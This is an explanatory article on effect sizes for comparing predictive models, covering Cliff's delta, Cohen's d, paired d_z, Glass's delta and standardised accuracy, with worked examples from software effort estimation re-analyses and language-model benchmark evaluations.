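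| Cohen's d | δ from the formula | Usual cut-off for δ | Probability of superiority from the formula | Vargha and Delaney's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.147 | 0.556 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.638 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.474 | 0.714 | 0.71 |

The usual cut-offs for δ come from a different quantity, Cohen's percentage of non-overlap between two normal curves. If we draw the curves on the same axes, the non-overlap is the share of the total area that lies under only one of them. Becker's (2000) lecture notes, *Effect Size (ES)*, list it as 14.7%, 33.0% and 47.4% for a d of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. easystats' *Convert Standardized Differences to Common Language Effect Sizes* gives the formula as [2Φ(d/2) − 1]/Φ(d/2). For a d of 0.2 this comes to 14.76%, which should round to 14.8%, but the printed table has 14.7% and the cut-off for δ is 0.147, so both have the same rounding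 error.

Meissel and Yao defend the conversion by interpreting δ as the degree of non-overlap between two distributions, so that a non-overlap of 33% serves as a "bridge" between a d of 0.5 and a δ of 0.33. But δ does not measure non-overlap. Suppose A's errors are always between 9 and 11 hours, while half of B's are between 4 and 6 and the other half between 14 and 16. The two sets of errors do not overlap at all, yet each model has the smaller error in half the pairs, so δ is 0.

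The mistake also affects Meissel and Yao's comparison of δ with d. For teachers' ratings of 55 pupils at two schools on a four-point scale, they find a δ of 0.12, which they convert to a d of 0.16. They also calculate d directly from the ratings (with Hedges' correction), get 0.31, and conclude that the direct calculation overestimates the effect by 0.15. The normal formula converts 0.12 to a d of about 0.21, so their choice of conversion accounts for a third of the discrepancy. Ties, which make up a third of the pairs, also lower δ. The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in the direct d, whose 95% interval runs from −0.23 to 0.85.

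The formula converts the usual cut-offs for δ to d values of 0.26, 0.60 and 0.90, which are stricter than Cohen's. The same result can therefore get two labels. In the five-case example, δ is 0.28, which is small by the usual cut-offs, while the probability of superiority is 0.64, which is medium by Vargha and Delaney's. Similarly, a δ of 0.13 is negligible or small, and one of 0.45 is medium or large, depending on the cut-offs. Torchiano's package uses Cohen's boundaries for d, so for normal errors with a d of 0.55 it would label the difference medium by d and small by δ. Authors who use a label should say which set of cut-offs it comes from, though the number itself is more informative.

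### What delta leaves out

If both models in the five-case example predicted the same five projects, their errors could be paired in many ways, two of which appear below.

| A's error | B's error on the same project, first arrangement | B's error on the same project, second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 40 | 12 | 12 |

A is closer on four of the five projects in the first arrangement but on only two in the second. Delta is 0.28 in both, because it compares A's error on each project with B's errors on all five.

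The paired version of Cliff's delta is the share of cases on which A has the smaller error minus the share on which B does. It is 0.6 in the first arrangement and −0.2 in the second, so the ordinary and paired versions can favour different models. Means do not have this problem, because the average of the case-by-case differences always equals the difference between the two averages (here four hours in B's favour). Pairing only makes the estimate more precise.

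Meissel and Yao generally prefer the ordinary version even for matched data, because they want to know how far a whole class has shifted. The paired version is more directly useful for choosing between two models for the next project, because it measures how often each model is closer on the same project.

Neither version accounts for the size of each difference. If A's errors are 100, 101 and 102 hours and B's are 103, 104 and 105, δ is 1, and it would still be 1 if B's errors were ten times as large. Non-parametric measures such as δ therefore discard information that a user may need, so Meissel and Yao are too generous when they say that the only drawback of these measures, even for normal data, is that they are harder to calculate. Macbeth and colleagues consider d the better estimate for normal data and recommend δ as a supplement.

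When answers are scored only as right or wrong, δ equals the difference in accuracy. If one language model answers 80% of questions correctly and another 75%, the first scores higher in 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% of the pairs and lower in 0.20 × 0.75 = 15%, and the rest are ties. δ is therefore 0.05, and the paired version gives the same figure. By the usual cut-offs, any gap below 14.7 percentage points would count as negligible, including an improvement from 86% to 100%.

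## How can a statistically significant improvement be too small to matter?

A change to a model can reduce its errors consistently enough to pass a significance test, but by too little for anyone to benefit from adopting it. Shepperd and MacDonell illustrated this in 2012 by re-analysing three published comparisons of models that estimate software project effort. Shepperd had co-written all three, and used them to show that he was as "culpable" as anyone else in the field.

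The re-analysis asks three questions:

1. Does the model predict better than random guessing?
2. Could the difference between the two models be due to chance?
3. Is the difference large enough to matter in practice?

Each question exposed a problem in one of the studies.

### Guessing as a baseline

A mean absolute residual of 300 hours would be excellent for projects that take 10,000 hours and useless for projects that take 200. To put such figures in context, Shepperd and MacDonell compare them with the errors of random guessing. The computer "predicts" the hours for a project by picking one of the other projects at random and using its true hours. It does this for every project, calculates the mean absolute residual, and repeats the whole procedure about 1,000 times. Standardised accuracy (SA) compares a model with the average of these runs:

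SA = (1 − MAR / MAR of guessing) × 100,

where MAR is the mean absolute residual. A perfect model has an SA of 100%, guessing has 0%, and a model that does worse than guessing has a negative SA. The runs also show how accurate a guesser can be by luck. Before accepting that a model predicts anything, the authors want its error to be lower than about 95% of the guessing runs.

The four projects in the first section's example took 100, 400, 1,000 and 250 hours. The six possible pairs differ by 300, 900, 150, 600, 150 and 750 hours, so guessing is off by 475 hours on average. Model A, with a mean absolute residual of 100 hours, has an SA of 79%, and model B, with 102.5 hours, has 78%.

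Averaging over all the pairs gives the exact error of guessing without simulation. Langdon, Dolado and colleagues (2016), in *Exact Mean Absolute Error of Baseline Predictor, MARP0*, recommend an exact calculation that also allows a project's own value to be drawn. They object that the original scheme, by never drawing that value, excludes some correct guesses, which makes guessing look slightly too inaccurate and SA slightly too high. Their change multiplies the error of guessing by (n − 1)/n. With four projects, this lowers A's SA from 79% to 72%, but with the 77 projects in the largest of the three studies, it lowers the best model's SA only from 67.6% to 67.1%.

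It is debatable whether the original figure was biased. Someone guessing the hours for a new project can only draw on other projects, so excluding the project's own value seems more realistic. But including it makes sense if the data set is the whole population of interest.

### Two models that did no better than guessing

In a 2005 study of 16 telecoms projects, the Atkinson data set, both methods compared had larger errors than the median guessing run. The study tested a method that adjusts estimates by analogy towards the average. Its mean absolute residual was 291.6 hours, 40 hours less than the 331.6 for a version of analogy without the adjustment. The median for the guessing runs was 283.0 hours, which gives the two methods SAs of −3% and −17%. The 40-hour improvement means little if neither method can predict these projects. To beat 95% of the guessing runs, a method would have needed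 an error below 210.8 hours, an SA of about 26%.

Shepperd and MacDonell describe both methods as worse than guessing, but 16 projects are too few to establish that. The adjusted method's error is typical of a guessing run. If the errors of guessing runs are roughly normally distributed, about 13% of runs would have a larger error than the unadjusted method. The data therefore provide no evidence that either method works, but they don't show that guessing is better. Shepperd and MacDonell also warn against concluding that the methods are poor in general, because both assumed that effort grows in proportion to a project's size, which is not how researchers normally use analogy.

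Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. Shepperd and MacDonell incorrectly write that over many runs its error will converge on that of using the sample mean. In the four-project example, guessing is off by 475 hours on average, compared with 375 for always predicting the mean of the other three projects and 337.5 for always predicting their median. The median therefore has an SA of 29% even though it uses no information about the project being predicted. If the true values are normally distributed, always predicting the mean also has an SA of about 29% in a large data set. In the 77-project study, a model needed an SA of only 13.9% to beat 95% of the guessing runs, so a method that makes nearly the same prediction for every project could pass this test.

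*A Baseline Model for Software Effort Estimation* (2021) recommends an automatically fitted linear regression as a harder baseline. It argues that a baseline should generally beat both random guesses and estimates based only on the distribution of past values.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model appears to work. Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro (2022), in *Agile Effort Estimation*, retested Deep-SE, a neural network that reads the description of a software task and estimates the effort in story points (a relative unit that programming teams use). Deep-SE had significantly smaller errors than the mean of past tasks in 27 of 42 comparisons, but significantly smaller errors than the median in only 8. By the labels in the study, the effect was negligible in five of those eight, small in two and large in one. (The study counts any probability of superiority below 0.60 as negligible, which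 is stricter than Vargha and Delaney's 0.56.)

The original Deep-SE study reported that the model beat both the mean and median baselines on all 16 of the study's projects. Tawosi and colleagues could reproduce the baseline results only by adding one story point to every mean and median prediction, a step the original paper does not mention.

Researchers now use language models for the same task. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) finds that showing a model five examples from a project significantly improves its estimates. Some of that gain may come from learning which numbers the team tends to use. The median story points of the same five examples would also capture some of this, so it is a useful baseline.

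### How a biased measure picked the winner

On the 18 projects in Telecom1, regression and analogy both clearly beat guessing, with SAs of 53.7% and 49.5% respectively. Regression's mean absolute residual was slightly smaller (124.7 against 136.0), but the difference was not significant. Yet the original 1997 paper had favoured analogy, because it judged accuracy by the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE), a popular measure that divides each absolute residual by the true value and averages the results. The MMRE was 38.8% for analogy and 85.6% for regression.

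Shepperd and MacDonell explain what is wrong with MMRE using two projects.

| Project | True value | Prediction | Absolute residual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 90 | 900% |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% |

Both predictions are off by 90, but the overestimate counts ten times as much as the underestimate. The relative error of an underestimate cannot exceed 100% unless the prediction is negative, while that of an overestimate has no limit. MMRE therefore favours models that predict too low. A model that predicted zero hours for every project would have an MMRE of exactly 100%, much better than the 237.1% for random guessing on Telecom1.

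This asymmetry helped analogy on Telecom1. One project took 992 hours, and analogy predicted 123. The 869-hour error is more than a third of analogy's total absolute error, but the relative error is only 88%, about an eighth of the total that MMRE averages. Using the median relative error instead of the mean narrows the gap to 30.4% for analogy against 36.2% for regression, although this measure is still asymmetric. MMRE also put regression at a disadvantage because regression is designed to minimise squared residuals rather than relative errors.

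Some users care more about relative errors than about hours, and Shepperd and MacDonell accept that the choice of measure depends on the user's goals. Such users could still treat overestimates and underestimates alike, for example by dividing the larger of the true and predicted values by the smaller, which gives 10 for both projects in the table.

Researchers had known about the problem for years. Kitchenham, MacDonell and colleagues (2001), in *What accuracy statistics really measure*, argued that MMRE should not be called a measure of accuracy because it measures the spread of the ratio between estimates and true values. Even the 1997 paper had mentioned concerns about MMRE, but it used the measure anyway to make its results comparable with other work. In 2025, Shepperd called this reason "not a strong argument". He also acknowledged that he and his co-author had wanted a particular outcome,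 which may have unconsciously influenced their analysis and reporting.

### An improvement of 0.177 standard deviations

In a 2002 study, Kirsopp and Shepperd tried to improve estimation by analogy. Shepperd and MacDonell re-analysed the study's results for the Desharnais data set, which covers 77 projects from a Canadian software house. Plain analogy predicted each project's effort from the two most similar projects, giving more weight to the closer match.

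The first improvement searched for the project features that gave the best predictions, because irrelevant features can lead to poor matches. The second also searched for the best set of past projects to draw on, to leave out those that were very unusual or had errors in their records.

| Method | Mean absolute residual | Standard deviation | SA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 4,149 | 4,220 | 0% |
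| Plain analogy | 2,265 | 2,664 | 45.4% |
| Analogy with selected features | 1,794 | 2,435 | 56.8% |
| Analogy with selected features and projects | 1,346 | 2,097 | 67.6% |

All three versions of analogy clearly beat guessing, since only 5% of the guessing runs had an error below 3,556 hours. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test that ranks the case-by-case differences by size, gave p = 0.035 for the first improvement and p < 0.0001 for the second. Someone who looked only at significance would count both as successes.

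For the size of the improvements, the authors used Glass's delta, which divides the reduction in error by the baseline's standard deviation. With plain analogy as the baseline, selecting features gives

Δ = (2,265 − 1,794) / 2,664 = 471 / 2,664 = 0.177,

and selecting both features and projects gives

Δ = (2,265 − 1,346) / 2,664 = 919 / 2,664 = 0.345.

With random guessing as the baseline, the best version has

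Δ = (4,149 − 1,346) / 4,220 = 2,803 / 4,220 = 0.664.

The first figure is below 0.2, Cohen's value for a small effect, so Shepperd and MacDonell call the result significant but not interesting. They describe the second as "worthwhile at the margin but not transformational". They find the third sobering because even the most sophisticated method has only a medium effect compared with guessing.

The signed-rank test benefits from pairing errors by project, whereas delta divides by the standard deviation of plain analogy's errors across all the projects. That standard deviation is larger than the average error, so even a reduction of several hundred hours gives a small delta. A large sample does not explain the significant result here, as 77 projects is a modest number.

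The case for dismissing the first improvement is weaker than it looks, partly because the improvement is only just significant. The test was one-tailed, so it counted only differences in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold.

The delta of 0.177 is also imprecise. The formula for separate groups gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.49, so the true effect could be well above 0.2. Accounting for the pairing would probably narrow the interval, but that requires the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences, which the re-analysis doesn't report.

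Finally, the improvement looks more useful when measured in hours. A reduction of 471 hours is 21% of plain analogy's average error, or about three months of full-time work for one person. A company might well want that if selecting the features took little effort.

### Better, not worse or indifferent

Shepperd and MacDonell use their results to state preferences between pairs of models. They call a model better if its advantage is statistically significant and large enough to matter. If the advantage is too small to justify the extra effort, they say only that the model is not worse. They can also be indifferent between two models.

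| Comparison on the Desharnais data | Glass's delta | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Selected features against plain analogy | 0.177 | Not worse |
| Selected features and projects against plain analogy | 0.345 | Better |
| Selected features and projects against selected features | 0.184 | Indifferent |

The paper says only that the last delta is below 0.2, but the published figures give (1,794 − 1,346)/2,435 = 0.184.

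The verdicts are not entirely consistent. The first and last comparisons in the table both have a significant difference and a delta below 0.2, but one is judged "not worse" and the other "indifferent". The authors are also indifferent between regression and analogy on Telecom1, where the test found no significant difference. So "indifferent" can mean either that a difference seems too small to matter or that the study may have been too small to find one. Someone choosing a model would want to know which, because more data could change the verdict on Telecom1.

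Researchers could also miss a large improvement made in small steps if they compared each new model only with the one before it and ignored any gain with a delta below 0.2. For example, neither step from plain analogy to the best version reaches 0.2, but together they reduce the average error by 919 hours and have a delta of 0.345. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline as well would reveal the combined gain.

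Shepperd and MacDonell chose the three studies largely for convenience, so the re-analysis cannot show how common such problems are. They say it was "depressingly easy" to find faults in published conclusions, and they call for a thorough audit. They left out a second data set from the 2002 study because it had since grown and they were not confident they could reproduce the results.

Their preferences are based only on accuracy. They note that users may also care whether a model is easy to use, whether its estimates can be explained, and whether it tends to predict too high or too low. Some of the searches for features and projects also required a great deal of computation, which a tiny gain in accuracy may not justify.

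## What does a small effect mean when errors vary widely from case to case?

Shepperd and MacDonell attribute the small effects in the 77-project data partly to the spread of the errors. Accuracy varied so much between projects that the variation largely masked any improvement, leaving "small differences between treatments and large differences within the samples". They also argue that a given gain has less impact when accuracy varies hugely than when it hardly varies.

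That is true of some gains but not others. The next table shows three invented improvements to an effort model, each with a Cohen's d of 0.1, half of Cohen's value for a small effect.

| Improvement | Average reduction in error | Standard deviation of errors | Standard deviation of case-by-case differences | Projects that benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 54% |
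| Useful but unreliable | 20 hours | 200 hours | 200 hours | 54% |
| Steady | 20 hours | 200 hours | 10 hours | 98% |

(The last column assumes that the differences are normally distributed.)

The trivial improvement makes estimates 12 minutes more accurate, which is unlikely to change anyone's plans. The unreliable improvement helps on average, but a manager with a single project would have a 46% chance of getting a worse estimate from it. A company with 400 such projects could expect to reduce its total error by 8,000 hours, and would have a 98% chance of reducing it by at least some amount.

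The steady improvement removes about 20 hours of error from nearly every project, so it is worth having even for a manager with only one project. Its d is small only because some projects are much harder to estimate than others, whichever model the company uses.

Cohen's d cannot distinguish between a trivial gain, an unreliable gain and a steady one. Readers need the reduction in error, in hours, to see whether a gain is trivial, and the spread of the case-by-case differences in error to see whether it is steady.

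### Dividing by the spread of paired differences

Suppose both models' errors have a standard deviation of σ, and write r for the correlation between them (1 if the models' errors rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated). The standard deviation of the case-by-case differences is then σ√(2(1 − r)). Dividing the average difference by this gives a paired effect size, usually written d_z:

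d_z = d / √(2(1 − r)).

d and d_z are equal when the correlation r is 0.5. At higher correlations d_z is larger, and when r is 0.98 it is five times d. In the first section's four-project example, d is only 0.02 but d_z is 0.16, because both models did badly on the same project.

Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, works through an example with ten ratings of each of two films. The averages are 8.7 and 7.7, and the standard deviations are 0.82 and 0.95. If 20 different people gave the ratings, d is 1.13. If ten people each rated both films, the correlation between the two sets of ratings is 0.73 and d_z is 1.50.

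Assuming normal distributions, the first film has a 79% chance of getting the higher rating if two randomly chosen people each rate a different film, but a 93% chance if one person rates both. In the ten observed pairs of ratings, eight people preferred the first film and two rated the films equally. A new study with 95% power would need 44 people if each saw one film, but only eight if each saw both.

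Researchers disagree about which of the two is the real effect size. Some want a measure that does not depend on the study's design, so they can combine studies that used separate groups with studies that used pairs. They regard d_z as an overestimate, because a higher correlation makes a difference easier to detect without making it larger. Others see the variation between people as irrelevant to the hypothesis and want an effect size that matches the significance test.

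Lakens generally recommends reporting versions of d that stay comparable across designs, such as the mean difference divided by the average of the two standard deviations. Readers who need d_z, for example to plan a paired study, can calculate it from a paired t-test as t/√n.

Ordinary d compares the gain with how much errors vary between projects, while d_z indicates how consistently the new model is better on the same project. Someone choosing a predictive model still needs to know the gain in hours.

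Papers on language models use both under the name "Cohen's d". *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares two ways of building a model from many specialised sub-networks. It computes d from the differences in accuracy on nine benchmarks, dividing their average by their standard deviation. The average gain was about 0.8 percentage points at all three model sizes tested, but d ranged from 0.26 to 0.49, so nearly all of the variation in d must come from how consistent the gain was across benchmarks.

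*COMPASS* (2026), which describes a method for adapting models to many languages, divides the mean gain by the pooled standard deviation of the scores across languages. This can make a consistent gain look small. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points across languages and a method added exactly one point in every language, this d would be only 0.1. Both papers call their effects "small", "medium" and so on, but the two calculations could give the same gain different labels.

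### What pairing reveals about the 77 projects

In the 77-project re-analysis, the signed-rank test was paired but Glass's delta was not, so the p-values allow a rough estimate of the unreported d_z. A one-tailed p-value of 0.035 corresponds to a z of 1.81, and dividing by √77 gives 0.21. The table applies the same arithmetic to both steps. (The paper does not state outright which comparison produced the smaller p-value, but the wording suggests that it was the second step.)

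| Step | Reduction in average error | Glass's delta | p-value | Estimated d_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From plain analogy to selected features | 471 hours | 0.177 | 0.035 | 0.21 |
| From selected features to selected features and projects | 448 hours | 0.184 | below 0.0001 | above 0.42 |

The two steps have nearly the same delta, but the second looks at least twice as consistent. If the differences were normally distributed, selecting features would improve the estimate on about 58% of projects, and then selecting projects as well would improve it on at least 66%. The first step therefore resembles the useful but unreliable gain in the opening table.

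These estimates are rough because the signed-rank test uses the ranks of the differences rather than their sizes. Many small improvements could produce a very low p-value even if a few large failures cancelled much of the average gain. Still, the p-values suggest that Shepperd and MacDonell were too quick to be indifferent about the second step just because its delta was below 0.2.

### Dividing by the spread of repeated runs

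An effect size can depend heavily on its denominator. Plain analogy reduced the average error from 4,149 hours with random guessing to 2,265. Shepperd and MacDonell divide this reduction by 4,220, the standard deviation of the guessing errors across projects, and get an effect size of 0.45.

The effect size could also be calculated by dividing the difference in average error by the standard deviation of guessing's average error across runs of 77 guesses. The paper does not give that standard deviation, but the runs had a mean of 4,149 hours, and 5% of them averaged below 3,556. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is (4,149 − 3,556)/1.645, or about 360 hours, which gives an effect size of about 5.

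The 0.45 is the gain relative to the spread of errors on single projects. The 5 means that a guesser would almost never match analogy's average over these 77 projects by luck. With four times as many similar projects, the 0.45 would stay about the same, but the 5 would roughly double, because averages over more projects vary less. The 5 therefore measures evidence, much like the t statistic.

Shepperd and MacDonell describe their largest effect, 0.664, as about two thirds of "one standard deviation of the accuracy statistic". This wording can confuse readers, because the 0.664 uses the standard deviation of individual errors. The accuracy statistic is an average over the projects, so its standard deviation would be about 360 hours.

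A trivial gain in accuracy can look large when it is divided by the spread across repeated training runs. Suppose two image classifiers are each trained several times, with a different random seed each time to set the starting weights and other random choices. One averages 90.10% accuracy and the other 90.13%, and both have a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points across seeds. The better classifier gets only three more images right in every 10,000, but dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives a d of 3, almost four times Cohen's value of 0.8 for a large effect.

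The spread across seeds matters to anyone asking whether a training method would keep its advantage when run again. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, uses it to plan experiments. With a standard deviation of about 5 points across seeds, a researcher needs 16 runs of each method to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2. The guide warns that the calculation is meaningless if it uses another kind of spread, such as fluctuations during a single run.

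*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured the spread across seeds by retraining a language model with the same data and settings. With about 1,000 test items, the choice of items alone gave a margin of error of ±3.4 points, and variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. A margin of error based only on the test items would therefore have made small differences between training methods look far more certain than they were.

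### When a standard error ends up in the denominator

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) tested whether worked examples in a prompt help language models sort 200 news articles by topic. Two examples raised the F1 score of Google's Gemini Flash Lite from 0.886 to 0.922. F1 combines false alarms and missed cases and runs from 0 to 1. The gain was not significant (p = 0.23), but the paper reports an effect size of d = 1.70.

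The paper's formula for d divides the difference between the models by the standard deviation of scores across individual articles. For a model that is right about nine times in ten, that standard deviation is about 0.3, so d should be roughly 0.12. The published confidence intervals imply that the standard error of each F1 score is about 0.02, and dividing the difference in F1 by that gives 1.8, close to the reported 1.70. With 200 articles, a true effect of 1.70 standard deviations across articles would have produced a tiny p-value.

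The same problem probably explains a d of 10.98 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose score rose from 0.525 to 0.866. Dwivedi and Soni warn readers not to take this number literally, and attribute it to near-zero variance when the prompt had no examples. But right-or-wrong scores have nearly their largest possible variance when a model is right about half the time. If the denominator were the spread across articles, d would be about 0.8, which is large but not extraordinary.

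Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, explicitly use "effect size" for a difference divided by its standard error, which statisticians usually call a z-score. They used 61 data sets to compare models that find names of people, places and organisations in text. One model, Glot500, beat another, mBERT, by 12.24 points on average, with an "effect size" of 41.70. When they used ten randomly chosen data sets at a time, to reflect uncertainty about which languages and tasks matter, the "effect size" fell to 3.61.

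The fall from 41.70 to 3.61 shows how much the certainty of the result depends on the choice of data sets, but it does not mean that Glot500's advantage was any smaller. In the same analysis, a gap of only 0.79 points between Glot500 and a third model had an "effect size" of 2.43 with all the data sets. By Cohen's labels, that would be a huge effect, but it means only that the gap is 2.43 standard errors from zero.

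Standard errors are also easy to underestimate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Solomon Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Dividing a gap by such a standard error makes the ratio 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as it should be.

### Noise from questions and noise from answers

For right-or-wrong scores, d is small even when the gain is valuable. Between models with 90% and 91% accuracy, d is only about 0.03, although the better model makes 10% fewer mistakes. Pairing the scores by question raises the effect size only a little. If the better model correctly answers every question that the other does, plus one more in every hundred, d_z is about 0.10, still well below Cohen's benchmark of 0.2 for a small effect.

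Language models complicate this further because their answers to the same question can vary. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of a model's scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question.

Question noise arises because a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have, and some questions are harder than others. Answer noise arises because a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces answer noise but not question noise. Researchers can reduce question noise by using more questions, or by making a paired comparison, which removes the part of the noise that both models share.

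Wang illustrates the difference with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. For a model with 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/164), or about 4 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between two separately tested models is √2 times as large, so the gap must be at least 1.96 of these larger standard errors, or about 11 points, to be significant.

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
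|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Combining pairing with averaging can therefore reveal gaps several times smaller. It also changes the paired effect size. Write Q for the part of the variance of the paired differences that comes from questions, A for the part that comes from answers, and K for the number of answers each model gives to each question. Then

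d_z = gap / √(Q + A/K).

As K increases, the denominator shrinks and d_z rises, even though the models and the gap between them stay the same.

In Wang's data, two versions of a model, trained from the same starting point, attempted the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per problem, the gap between them was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five successive training snapshots of each model raised this to 3.5, turning an inconclusive result into a clear one. Dividing these figures by √500 gives d_z, which rose from about 0.08 to 0.16. This is close to what the formula predicts, because the standard error from questions was only about a sixth of that from answers.

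Wang also gives an extreme example, in which model A has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B has a 61% chance. B's advantage is the same on every question, so Q is zero and d_z can grow without limit.

| Answers per question | Average gap | d_z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 0.014 |
| 100 | 1 point | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 1.4 |

Someone who asks each question once would hardly notice B's advantage, and someone who takes the most common of many answers would get nearly every question right with either model. But with enough answers, a researcher could report a highly significant difference and a very large d_z. Wang concludes that averaging can make an arbitrarily small but consistent change significant, so researchers need a separate standard for effect size.

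When each model answers each question only once, pairing often changes the effect size little. Wang finds that on most benchmarks, the variance of the paired differences between two models of similar accuracy is about the same as the variance of one model's scores. This implies a correlation of about 0.5, where d and d_z are equal. The two differ more when researchers average many answers per question or compare very similar models. A paper that reports d_z should therefore state how many answers per question it averaged.

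### The case against standardising

All these problems come from dividing by a standard deviation. Baguley (2009) argues in *Standardized or simple effect size* that psychologists should usually report differences in their original units instead. A standardised effect depends on both the size of a difference and the variability of the data, so it can change when the difference has not.

Random measurement error can make d smaller without changing the expected difference in the original units. If it accounts for 36% of the variance in a set of scores, a true d of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × √0.64, or 0.4.

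The choice of cases also affects d. Errors usually vary less when a study tests effort models only on projects of similar size than when it includes every kind of project, so reducing the error by the same number of hours gives a larger d.

Standardising can reverse which of two effects looks larger. Baguley describes an experiment on how much people slow down when they respond to a sound they recently had to ignore. Older adults slowed by 86 milliseconds and younger adults by 53, but d was 0.58 for the older group and 0.83 for the younger. The older group's d was smaller because their response times varied more. The researchers who ran the experiment argue that this problem helped to create an apparent age difference in earlier work.

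Baguley recommends a confidence interval for the difference in its original units, because it keeps the size of the effect separate from the uncertainty about it. The University of Melbourne's *What is an effect size?* quotes similar advice from the American Psychological Association, which prefers unstandardised measures when the units mean something in practice, such as the number of cigarettes smoked per day. Hours of project work meet that condition.

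The main reply is that researchers often need to compare results measured on different scales. According to an article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, differences in original units may be enough for familiar measures such as IQ or weight. But many psychologists devise measures for a single study, and readers can't easily judge a three-point difference on an unfamiliar scale.

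Predictive modelling has a similar problem when data sets contain projects of very different sizes. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), a study of models that detect distorted patterns of thinking in text, similarly argues that effect sizes would put classifier studies with different data sets on one scale. It criticises machine-learning researchers for rarely using them.

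The need for a common scale is real, but it does not have to involve a standard deviation. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* recommends Cohen's kappa, which compares a classifier with chance:

kappa = 1 − (classifier's error rate / error rate expected by chance).

Kappa has the same form as Shepperd and MacDonell's standardised accuracy, which divides a model's average error by that of random guessing. A classifier with 91% accuracy has a kappa of 0.82 if there are two equally common classes and 0.90 if there are ten. Pairing the results changes neither measure, and collecting more answers per question makes both more precise without systematically increasing them.

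Standardised measures depend on the mix of cases. Adding a few enormous projects to a data set would make random guessing much less accurate, which could raise a model's standardised accuracy even if the model were no better on the other projects. Baguley warns that a common scale does not by itself make a comparison legitimate. Where possible, he suggests using a scale that suits the purpose of the research, such as financial cost. A study of effort estimates could convert errors into the cost of idle staff and late delivery, although those costs would differ between companies.

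Reviewers will sometimes still need a standardised effect. Baguley advises authors to publish enough descriptive statistics for readers to calculate other measures themselves. For a paired comparison of two models, that means the number of cases, the mean and standard deviation of each model's errors, and the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences. Reviewers can then choose which standard deviation to use as the denominator.

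## Why do studies that ignore effect size reach conflicting conclusions?

A study that compares two predictive models estimates how much their accuracy differs. If it ignores effect size, it reports only that one model is better or that there is no difference. When the true difference is small, two sound studies can easily reach different conclusions even when their estimates are compatible.

Shepperd and MacDonell's preferences ("better", "not worse" and "indifferent") allow an exact definition of conclusion instability. Let S be a measure of accuracy, such as the mean absolute residual, in the population of interest. Each study estimates the difference S(A) − S(B) and converts the estimate into a preference. A ≺ B means that a study's result favours model B, and A ∼ B means that it favours neither. Conclusions are unstable when the preferences from a set of studies do not fit into a single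 order. This happens if one study finds A ≺ B and another finds B ≺ A, or if the preferences from three studies form a cycle: A ≺ B, B ≺ C and C ≺ A.

Indifference need not be transitive. Suppose three models have average errors of 100, 108 and 116 hours, and a user ignores any gap below ten hours. The user is indifferent between the first two models and between the last two, but prefers the first to the third. Under this definition of indifference, a study that finds a winner does not contradict one that finds no difference. Reviewers who count results still record the two as disagreeing, and small effects produce many such pairs of studies.

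### How often identical studies disagree

Suppose two research groups make the same comparison on separate samples of the same size, and each study has power π. The probability that exactly one of them finds a significant difference is

π(1 − π) + (1 − π)π = 2π(1 − π).

If two independent studies test the same real effect with equal power, the chance that only one finds a statistically significant result is highest, at 50%, when the power is 0.5. At the usual target of 80% power, the chance is still 32%.

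With 77 cases and a paired effect size of 0.2, the test statistic is on average 0.2 × √77, or about 1.75. Significance requires 1.96, so these studies have a power of about 0.42, and most will miss the effect. The probability that one of two such studies finds a significant effect and the other doesn't is 2 × 0.42 × 0.58, or about 49%. Selecting features in the 77-project data had an estimated paired effect of 0.21, so a repeat on 77 similar projects would have had about an even chance of reaching the same conclusion.

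*Comparing the Results of Replications in Software Engineering* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) extends the calculation to longer series. The probability that n identical studies will all be significant is πⁿ, where π is the power of each study. An experiment on 20 developers with a true d of 0.8 has a power of about 35%, so two such experiments will both be significant 12% of the time, and three only 4% of the time. A d of 0.8 is large by Cohen's labels, but power depends on sample size as well as effect size.

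### How often the estimates point in opposite directions

In *Replication studies considered harmful*, Shepperd (2018) simulated 10,000 experiments that compared two treatments in separate groups. He paired the experiments at random, which gave 5,000 originals with one replication each. Within each version of the simulation, the experiments differed only in which cases the computer drew at random.

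| Version | Pairs with opposite signs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No true effect | 2,496 | 50% |
| Small true effect | 1,680 | 34% |
| No true effect, data with outliers | 2,514 | 50% |
| Small true effect, data with outliers | 2,435 | 49% |

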